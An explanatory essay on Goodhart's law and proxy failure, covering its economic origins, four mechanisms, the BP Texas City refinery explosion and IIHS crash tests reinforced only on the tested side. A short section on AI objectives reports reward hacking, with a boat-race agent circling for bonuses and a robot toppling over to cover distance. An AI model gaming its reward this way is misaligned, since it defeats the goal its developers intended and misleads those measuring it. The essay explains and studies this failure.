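# Goodhart's law in safety-critical engineering and in the objectives given to AI systems

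## Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want from it once they use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about the money supply in 1975. Other writers have since applied it to exam results, hospital waiting times and crime figures. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems to raise a numerical score that rarely matches exactly what they want.

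The goal is what the people setting a target want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the goal. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn may use their exam marks as a proxy for learning. Proxy failure happens when the proxy improves, or looks good, while the goal stagnates or gets worse.

People usually have a sound reason for using a proxy. Some goals concern events too rare to count. A chemical plant with a one-in-thirty chance of a major explosion each year has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through thirty years without one, so its managers can learn little from a clean record. Other goals can be measured only after a delay. *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, from the Californian economic forecasting centre CERF, explains that central banks want stable prices but their decisions take effect only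 after long and variable lags, so they have to steer by an estimate of inflation one or two years ahead. Direct measurement can also be too destructive. An engineer would have to break every weld in a pipeline to learn exactly how much load each one can bear. And for some goals, such as whether a pupil has understood a poem, no direct measurement exists.

A metric can describe a system or motivate the people in it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) counts both as real benefits but warns that using metrics naively can distort the system and undermine the original goal.

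### Three statements of the law

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly adopted growth of the money supply as an intermediate target for controlling inflation. Money can be counted narrowly or broadly, and each country tended to pick the measure, or aggregate, whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the sharp inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. The governor of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

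At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence and no deeper analysis. The entry does offer two explanations after the fact. One is close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control them, so relationships observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one. The other is that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may alter their own conduct, or look away while others manipulate the figures, to claim a success.

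The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar law independently and, by Manheim's account, earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his statement that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrated both effects with the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also undermine justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed.

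The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in British universities. It says that once people turn a measure into a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, and that Goodhart's original formulation does not use the word "gaming".

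These statements differ in strength. Goodhart described a correlation that weakens when it is used for control, which can happen without anyone cheating. Campbell's statement also includes damage to the activity being measured. Strathern's sentence covers every measure and drops Goodhart's "tend to". That makes it easy to remember but false if taken literally, because a measure can lose accuracy as a target and still be well worth using. Some later writers go further and treat proxy failure as inherent in all goal-seeking systems.

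### Four mechanisms

None of the three statements explains why the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, starting from a simple model. A regulator, their word for whoever sets the target, wants states of the world in which the goal G is high but can observe only the proxy M, so it keeps the states in which M reaches some threshold and rejects the rest. Optimisation pressure is how hard, and over how many options, a person or system searches for a higher proxy score. It increases when the regulator raises the threshold or searches through more states.

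The mildest mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, is the selection of measurement error. If the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, the options with the highest scores tend to have both a high value on the goal and noise that raises their score. *New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI alignment, uses basketball as an example. Height helps a player, but the best player at the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

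Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Height is again an example, since Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his size to a pituitary disorder and could walk only with leg braces. Sometimes the relationship between the proxy and the goal was always approximate, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and the error becomes visible only further along. In other cases, the relationship changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so the readings no longer match the damage as they did at lower speeds.

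In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a quantity that is correlated with the goal but does not produce it. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the average without teaching the pupils anything. Subtler interventions can weaken the correlation itself. Suppose scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test technique, scores may rise on both, but pupils now differ less in that skill, so a score on one test becomes a poorer guide to a score on the other. Causal Goodhart does not require ignorance. A planner may understand wind perfectly and still find that a large group of windmills slows the wind on which the plan relied.

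The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires another party with goals of its own. An aspiring player who knows that scouts want height can lie about it. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell the story, which they treat as possibly legendary, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. People can also game a measure without lying or breaking a rule. Hood and Piotrowska describe a Soviet cartoon from the 1950s in which a nail factory meets a target set in tons by making one enormous nail. A common and less noticeable response is effort substitution, in which people shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work, as when teachers drop a subject that is not on the exam.

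Goodhart returned to adversarial behaviour almost fifty years after his Sydney paper. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who builds a prediction formula from data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes it. The people it scores can then adjust their own data at some cost. Suppose the formula adds β points for each unit of a reported quantity, and exaggerating by a units costs a person ca²/2, where a higher c means a higher cost. The person gains βa points, so the best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 1, everyone exaggerates by 2 units, gains 4 points and bears a cost of 2. A statistician who knows c can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 4 points from every score. People keep exaggerating even so, because anyone who stopped would now score 4 points too low. Predictable gaming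 like this leaves the measure usable but wastes everyone's effort. The correction also depends on knowing the cost of manipulation, which a regulator facing an unfamiliar trick will not know.

The mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. More accurate measurement reduces the risk of selecting for measurement error, but it does little against a person who can change the quantity being measured.

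### A worked example

Suppose a foundation has to choose between projects. Let G be a project's true quality and e the error in the trial that assesses it. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. The foundation sees only the trial result,

M = G + e.

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) draws two thousand points from this model to show how far results spread beyond the true values.

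Now take a project with a result of M = 4. Since G and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, on average each accounts for half of the 4. The expected quality is therefore 2. In general, for independent normal variables with mean 0,

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 1/2. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality at M = 4 would fall to 0.8; with a standard deviation of one half it would rise to 3.2.

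So the proxy overstates the goal by a factor of two. The foundation should still fund the project, because an average project has quality 0 and this one has only about a 0.2% chance of being worse than that. Searching harder doesn't spoil the result either. If the foundation always picks the project with the highest M, the averages are as follows.

| Projects compared | Average M of the winner | Average G of the winner |
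|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the columns widens as optimisation pressure grows, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable. But the right-hand column keeps rising too, so this is not proxy failure in the sense defined above. The foundation goes wrong only if it takes the number it sees at face value, and it can avoid that by discounting the result. However, a heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, can undo the benefit of searching harder.

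The same arithmetic may explain part of what Goodhart saw in the 1970s. Each central bank had picked the monetary aggregate with the most stable record, and the best record in a group is usually partly due to luck. The chosen aggregates would probably have become somewhat less stable even if no bank or borrower had reacted to the target.

### How an AI system gets its objective

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Developers set these numbers by training the model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. For a language model, training begins with predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents.

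Reinforcement learning then shapes much of what the model does with that ability. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward behaviour more probable. An ordinary program can often check a sum or a piece of software and assign the reward. No such program exists for a letter of advice, so developers collect human judgements of many outputs and train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would rate a new one.

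The other source of objectives is written instructions, in which a developer or user describes in ordinary language what the model should do. The model receives this text along with the task. Instructions can describe the goal more directly than a score can, but they leave gaps, and how a model fills them depends on its training.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the goal behind the reward. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an article in a data-industry outlet, retells two familiar cases. In a simulated boat race, an AI system drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. A robot trained to move quickly made itself very tall and fell over, which covered the distance faster than walking. Both look like extremal Goodhart. Bonuses usually accompany progress in a race, and speed usually accompanies a good gait, but training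 searched well beyond ordinary ways of racing or walking. Neither case requires an intention to cheat, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Manheim and Garrabrant see a particular danger for AI because the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which AI increases.

### Questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a refinery, a car or a chatbot. The first is what the goal and the proxy were. Organisations do not always write the goal down, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the proxy failed. The second is who optimised the proxy and how hard. A manager with an annual bonus tries a few options, while a training algorithm may try millions. The third is how people discovered the gap between goal and proxy. Sometimes an accident reveals it, and sometimes a held-out test does, which the party under test can neither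 see nor train on. The fourth is what repaired the gap, and whether the repair was more than a new proxy with the same weakness.

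## Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

An oil refinery has to manage both personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, burns, vehicle accidents and similar events, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Protective clothing and careful habits prevent many of these injuries. Process safety concerns keeping flammable and toxic material inside the pipes and vessels. A large release can cause a fire or explosion that kills many people at once, and preventing one takes sound design, regular inspection, working alarms and trained operators.

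At its Texas City refinery, the oil company BP wanted to prevent both everyday injuries and process accidents such as explosions, but it measured mainly the injuries. Its proxy was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses that US law requires an employer to record, per 200,000 hours worked (about what 100 full-time workers work in a year). This was a sensible measure because minor injuries happen often enough to show a trend, and companies all count them in the same way, so managers can compare sites. Major explosions are too rare to show a trend. BP later set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel found that the United States had no generally accepted count of process accidents, and that other companies also relied on injury rates instead.

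### The explosion of 23 March 2005

That morning, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed about 8 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

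The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves lower down. The valves discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and a cloud of vapour formed on the ground. An idling diesel pickup probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. All of those killed were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

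Most of what went wrong involved longstanding problems that a count of falls and cuts would not have revealed. The drum and stack had a 1950s design. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting them to a flare, which burns off released vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Managers knew before the restart that the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly. The stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, of which BP investigated two as safety matters.

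### Two safety records

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. Over the same period, the number of losses of containment, in which material escapes from the equipment holding it, rose by half.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
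| Process-safety actions closed | 95% | not given | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

The count of reported leaks may have risen only because people reported more of them, but other evidence points to a real decline in safety. In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured, causing a fire that did $30 million of damage. By August the refinery accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. In September, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. The Baker Panel reported that the backlog of inspections had fallen from 8,050 in 2000, which suggests that not everything got worse. But BP's figures had gaps for several kinds of equipment, and the backlog grew again in 2004.

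Three people died at the site in 2004, including a contractor who fell inside a tower in May. The injury rate could still look excellent because the official rate excludes deaths. BP's own version included deaths but counted each one the same as any other recordable injury.

The injury rate is still a useful measure of personal safety. The Baker Panel credited BP with significantly improving personal safety and having a relatively effective system for managing it. But BP mistakenly treated that improvement as evidence about the risk of explosions as well.

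In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned the consultants Telos Group to examine the site's safety culture. They surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. The consultants explained that managers might behave this way because injuries counted for or against them at once, whereas the consequences of putting off maintenance might come years later, "on someone else's watch". On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety business plan listed as a key risk that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

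Senior executives had considered stepping in. BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that they didn't because injury rates had improved. This is the most direct evidence that the proxy affected a decision, in addition to failing to reflect the danger.

British regulators had already criticised BP for drawing conclusions about major hazards from injury figures, after three process accidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. BP agreed at the time that such figures could "provide a false sense of security". The American regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and before the explosion it had made only one planned process-safety inspection of Texas City, in 1998.

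### What the bonus paid for

Refinery staff received bonuses under the Variable Pay Plan, which based 50% of the bonus on cost measures and 10% on safety. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Senior managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and environment together usually carried less than 20% of the weight. The safety part covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety.

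The site's bonus scores rose despite the deaths. On 17 March 2005 the refinery's manager thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to raise the scores and "improve all of our payouts". The manager added that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

Audits, hazard studies and accident investigations produce process-safety actions, such as repairing an alarm or rewriting a procedure, which the site is supposed to close by set dates. In 2003 BP removed the closure rate from the bonus formula, a change that comes close to an experiment. The rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, although the site still had a target of 90%. By the end of 2004 the refinery had closed only a third of the actions from accident investigations.

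The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall in the closure rate to the change in the formula. That is an informed opinion about a single site with no comparison group, and the refinery was under pressure to save money in the same years. The rate can also overstate how much was fixed, because the Baker Panel found actions at BP's refineries that staff had marked as complete without correcting the underlying fault. The 95% may include such actions, and the payment may have encouraged them as well as real repairs. Even so, a fall of 16 percentage points soon after the payment stopped is what one would expect if people were moving their effort to work that was still rewarded.

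### Why paying for one task can starve another

Economists had modelled this behaviour long before the explosion. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer whose employee has several tasks. The employee puts effort t₁ into the first task and t₂ into the second, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer benefits from both but cannot see the effort. It has only an imperfect measure of the result, and for some tasks it has no measure at all. It pays a base wage plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second.

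An employee who works on both tasks will add effort to each until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

α₁ = ∂C/∂t₁ and α₂ = ∂C/∂t₂.

Suppose the efforts are full substitutes, so that an hour is equally tiring on either task. The cost then depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the two right-hand sides are equal. The employee will divide time between the tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If the employer cannot measure the second task, α₂ is zero, so the employee will divide time only if α₁ is also zero. With any bonus for the first task, however small, the employee will put no effort into the second.

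For a worked example, take a maintenance supervisor who spends a hours a week on personal safety and b hours on process safety. The benefit to the company, in some unit of money, is

10√a + 30√b.

The square roots mean that the first hours on each task do the most good, and the larger coefficient reflects the greater harm that an explosion can do. The supervisor is content to work 40 hours, and a week of h hours costs the supervisor (h − 40)²/2 in the same unit. (Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.)

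On a fixed wage, the supervisor works 40 hours and has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so the company can ask for the best split, which is 4 hours on personal safety and 36 on process safety. Suppose the company then adds a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of improvement in the injury record. An hour on process safety earns no bonus, so the supervisor spends all their time on personal safety. Their total hours rise to 42, the point at which the burden of one more hour equals the bonus of 2.

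| | Hours on personal safety | Hours on process safety | Benefit from personal safety | Benefit from process safety | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 36 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Bonus for the injury record | 42 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

The injury record improves greatly and the supervisor works longer, yet the company loses two-thirds of the benefit. This is proxy failure through effort substitution, even though the injury figures are correct. Cutting the bonus to 0.1 would not help, because the supervisor, now working 40.1 hours, would still spend all of them on personal safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the paid task perfectly.

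Full substitution between injury prevention and process safety is an extreme assumption. Process-safety work at Texas City shrank but did not stop, so either the two kinds of work competed only partly or people did some process-safety work because they cared about it. In the model, the result can reverse when work on one task makes the other easier, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measurable task. Fixing a leaking steam valve, for instance, prevents burns and keeps the plant in order. Whether an injury bonus harms process safety therefore depends on how much the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money.

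Another remedy in the model, besides dropping the bonus, is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. Texas City had a separate process-safety group, with a manager and four coordinators, but the pay of the managers who decided on repairs and staffing still depended on costs and injuries.

### The case for blaming the budget

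BP's bonus scheme gave cost five times the weight of safety, so another possible explanation is that budget cuts caused the disaster and the injury rate only hid the damage.

A 2002 BP review found that maintenance spending at the refinery had fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending 84% between 1992 and 2000. It attributed the plant's poor condition directly to the reduction in maintenance. Much of the decline in spending happened under the previous owner, Amoco, which merged with BP in 1999. After the merger, BP's leadership asked for a further 25% cut in costs, and Texas City came close to achieving it. The manager of another BP refinery refused to make the full cut because it seemed unsafe. In late 2004, BP's London headquarters asked for another 25% cut. The Texas City manager objected and had less than half of the cut restored.

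Total maintenance spending did rise by a third in 2003–2004, although much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to save costs, but it concluded that the company had not always provided enough.

The timing suggests that underfunding caused the decay. Equipment was deteriorating years before BP took closure rates out of the bonus formula, and an employee who ignored the injury rate would still have had too little money for repairs. The injury rate mattered later, when somebody might have stopped the decline. In February 2005 the refinery's managers showed visiting executives the Telos findings, the low closure rate, the three deaths and a "D" grade for equipment availability. The executives therefore knew about the problems, but a good injury rate gave them a reason to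 think that the site was nevertheless improving.

The two explanations are connected. Saving money was also a task that BP measured and rewarded heavily, and it competed with process safety for the same budget. In the several-task model, cost targets probably did more than injury targets to draw effort away from process safety. The Chemical Safety Board lists both cost-cutting and reliance on the injury rate among its main organisational findings. If BP had dropped the injury rate but kept the cost targets, the plant would probably have continued to deteriorate, although senior managers would have had one less reason to delay action.

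### Better indicators, and how well they have worked

The Baker Panel recommended that BP measure process safety directly, using both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count failures after they happen, such as losses of containment or alarms that did not work. Leading indicators track the condition of safeguards before anything fails, for example by counting overdue inspections. Each covers a weakness of the other, because lagging indicators reveal problems late and a plant with a perfect inspection record can still have a burst pipe.

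A company must also report and use the safety data it collects. In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would track both overdue inspections and losses of containment, but their report the following year gave figures for neither. BP also left both measures out of its performance contracts. By the time refinery data reached top executives, staff had often combined the sites into one total, which could hide a sharp rise in leaks at Texas City.

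The new indicators can fail as proxies too. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state reported no overdue inspections for 2000 to 2004, but BP's auditors had found 81 vessels, 37 tanks and 89 safety valves overdue for inspection there in 2002. The Baker Panel's consultants found more overdue equipment when they visited in 2006. Their visits worked as a rough held-out test, because the consultants chose what to examine and did not rely on the refinery's totals. BP's refineries also counted overdue inspections differently. Some recorded a whole piping system as one item, while others recorded each of the hundreds or thousands of points where inspectors measure pipe wall thickness.

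After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked for a common standard for safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published one in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment and Tier 2 the less serious ones, and companies can report both publicly. Tier 3 covers events that challenge a safety system, such as the opening of a relief valve, and Tier 4 covers the upkeep of safeguards, such as inspections and training. Companies use Tiers 3 and 4 inside each plant, where local knowledge matters more than comparison between plants. A third edition in 2021 required companies to weight events by severity, so a serious release counts more than a small one.

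The tiered system improves on injury rates because its top two tiers count the kind of event that destroyed the unit at Texas City, and its lower tiers track earlier signs of trouble. A company would therefore have to neglect or manipulate several measures at once to look safe while its plant deteriorated. The tiers are not independent, though, because the same managers often supply all the figures.

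It is harder to establish how far the standard has reduced accidents. In March 2025 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported, in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, that recipients had satisfactorily dealt with 25 of its 26 recommendations. The Board counts the new indicators among the industry's improvements, along with safer places for trailers and limits on working hours. But the review records what organisations adopted, which is a proxy for safety, and gives no figures on whether releases have become less frequent.

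The Chemical Safety Board's one open recommendation is that OSHA require a safety review before a company makes organisational changes that could affect process safety, including mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. BP did not carry out such a review of its cuts at Texas City, which caused much of the damage, and federal rules did not require one. The industry has improved its measurement of process safety, but by 2025 OSHA had still not changed the rule, and the Board classed its response as unacceptable.

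### Deepwater Horizon and Britain's railways

API RP 754 was published in April 2010. On the 20th of that month, an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 people died. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that required time off work. The following year Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistics. The blowout followed a failed cement seal and a pressure test that the crew misread, and the injury record did not cause it. But as at Texas City, people took the record of one hazard as reassurance about another.

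On Britain's railways, the injury count itself was wrong. In 2011 a review by the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, estimated that Network Rail, which runs the track, and its contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 injuries over five years. It attributed much of this to real or perceived pressure to keep the figures low. The undercount made the figures misleading even as a measure of personal safety.

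Some incidents at Texas City also went unreported. The refinery's 2005 business plan acknowledged that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, and in the Baker Panel's survey 47% of its operators agreed that workers generally did not bother to report minor process incidents. Protecting people who report injuries would have corrected much of the error in the railway's figures. It would also have made Texas City's injury rate more accurate, but even a perfect count of injuries would not have revealed that a tower had a broken level gauge.

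## Crash tests that hit only the driver's side

At Texas City, BP judged the risk of explosions by a measure of a different hazard. A crash test measures the right hazard, but only at a set speed, against a set barrier and with dummies in certain seats. Car makers know these conditions in advance and can design for them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit funded by car insurers. Since 1995 it has crashed new cars and rated each one good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its goal is to reduce deaths and injuries on the road, and the rating is its proxy for how well a car protects the people inside.

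### The small overlap test

In the Institute's original test, called the moderate overlap test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its width, on the driver's side. Most cars did badly in 1995, but by 2012 virtually all earned a good rating, so buyers could no longer learn much from the test. People were still dying in frontal crashes in these cars. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something, made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver.

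In 2012 IIHS introduced a test to reproduce these crashes. The car again travels at 40 mph, but the barrier is rigid and overlaps only 25% of the car's width. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version VI)* (2017) allows an error of one percentage point in the overlap and 0.6 mph in the speed. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. The rating depends on how far the car's structure intrudes into the cabin, what injuries the dummy's sensor readings indicate, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement.

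Two strong beams, the frame rails, run lengthwise through the front of a car and absorb much of the energy in most frontal crashes. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) defines small overlap crashes as those in which the force falls outside the rails. The test is hard because the cabin itself then has to withstand much of the impact. Claims Journal (2012) reported that of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were rated poor.

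*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models for the test. All the redesigns reinforced the cabin, and a third of them also added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, away from it. In eight models that IIHS crashed before and after the changes, intrusion fell by 2 to 18 inches. But the predicted risk of injury, which a rating based on intrusion alone would not measure, rose in three cases because the belts and airbags did not work well with the car's new motion.

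IIHS tested only the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. It also encouraged automakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. This was a reasonable way to use limited engineering time, provided someone later checked the passenger side.

### Seven SUVs crashed on the other side

In 2016, IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

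| Model | Looked symmetrical | Intrusion compared with driver's side | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Slightly more | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Virtually identical | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Slightly more | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Substantially more | Acceptable |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Substantially more | Marginal |
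| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | 10 inches more | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | 13 inches more | Poor |

The RAV4's passenger door opened during the crash, so a real passenger could have been thrown out. The Rogue's door-hinge pillar, the post at the front of the door, tore off completely.

The engineers had removed the bumper covers to compare the two sides, and five of the cars looked symmetrical. Two of those five, the Forester and the CX-5, still had much more intrusion on the passenger's side in the crash test. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side, which a visual inspection would miss.

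The result of one good rating in seven somewhat overstates the problem. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. Cars are also never fully symmetrical, since the supports for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. The other four cars showed clear signs of one-sided protection.

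Passengers in these cars were probably no worse off than before the test existed. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front* page for the RAV4, Toyota reinforced the driver's side in later model years but not the passenger's. Ford did the same with the Escape from the 2017 model year. In a driver-side test of the 2013 Escape, the upper hinge pillar moved about 10 inches into the cabin, and the dummy's readings implied a 100% risk of injury to the left thigh or hip. When IIHS crashed the passenger's side of the 2018 model, the pillar moved about as far, and the risk to the right thigh or hip was again 100%. Autoblog (2018) reported only 5 inches of intrusion on the 2018 model's driver's side. The passenger in a 2018 Escape thus had roughly the protection a driver had in 2013. For passengers, this was proxy failure, because their safety stagnated while the ratings rose, but drivers did benefit.

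In the 2016 study, IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the cars, the symmetrical CR-V and the asymmetrical RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide and must undergo a moderate overlap test in countries where the driver sits on the right. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

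The RAV4 is the more informative of the two cars because it did well on the side where foreign testers might hit it and badly on the other side, in a crash that only IIHS simulated. But it is only one car, and the moderate overlap test was also 17 years older and loads the main front structure, which may be easier to make equally strong on both sides. The result is consistent with makers having designed for the configurations they expected, but does not prove it.

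Carmakers strengthened the side that IIHS tested, with its encouragement and without cheating. The protection worked on the road as well as in the laboratory, unlike the emissions controls of the diesel cars in the next section.

### Deaths on the road

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, tested whether the driver-side rating predicts survival. They divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes, then adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% was not statistically significant. Improving a car from poor to acceptable thus seems to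 reduce the driver's risk of death much more than improving it from acceptable to good.

The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger than 12%. Federal records do not identify these crashes, so the study had to include frontal crashes of every kind. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and a good rating helps only in those, deaths in those crashes would have to fall by about half to produce a 12% reduction overall. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since a stronger cabin should also help in other crashes.

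The argument that the rating caused the reduction has two steps. The first is that the test changed how makers built cars, and the one-sided reinforcement is unusually good evidence of that. A general improvement in engineering would have strengthened both sides, but Toyota and Ford reinforced only the side that IIHS was testing.

The other step, from better designs to fewer deaths, is less certain. People choose their own cars, and those who choose a highly rated one may also drive more carefully. Belt use is a particular concern because Teoh and Monfort did not adjust for it. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, found that people in cars with lower ratings wore belts less often. Good-rated cars may also have other improvements, such as better airbags. However, a cabin that keeps its shape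 gives its occupants a better chance of surviving, and the death rates follow the order of the ratings, so some of the 12% is probably an effect of the design, although the study cannot establish how much.

Schumacher and colleagues went on to estimate how many lives the ratings had saved. They first calculated a rating's effectiveness, E, by comparing deaths per registered vehicle:

E = 1 − (death rate in good-rated cars / death rate in all other rated cars).

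The number of lives saved in a year is then

D × E × (g − g₀) / (1 − E × g),

where D is the number of deaths that year, g is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and g₀ is that share when the test began. For example, suppose 1,000 people die, E is 0.2, and the share of good cars has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 195 lives saved, meaning that 1,195 people would have died if the share had stayed at 10%.

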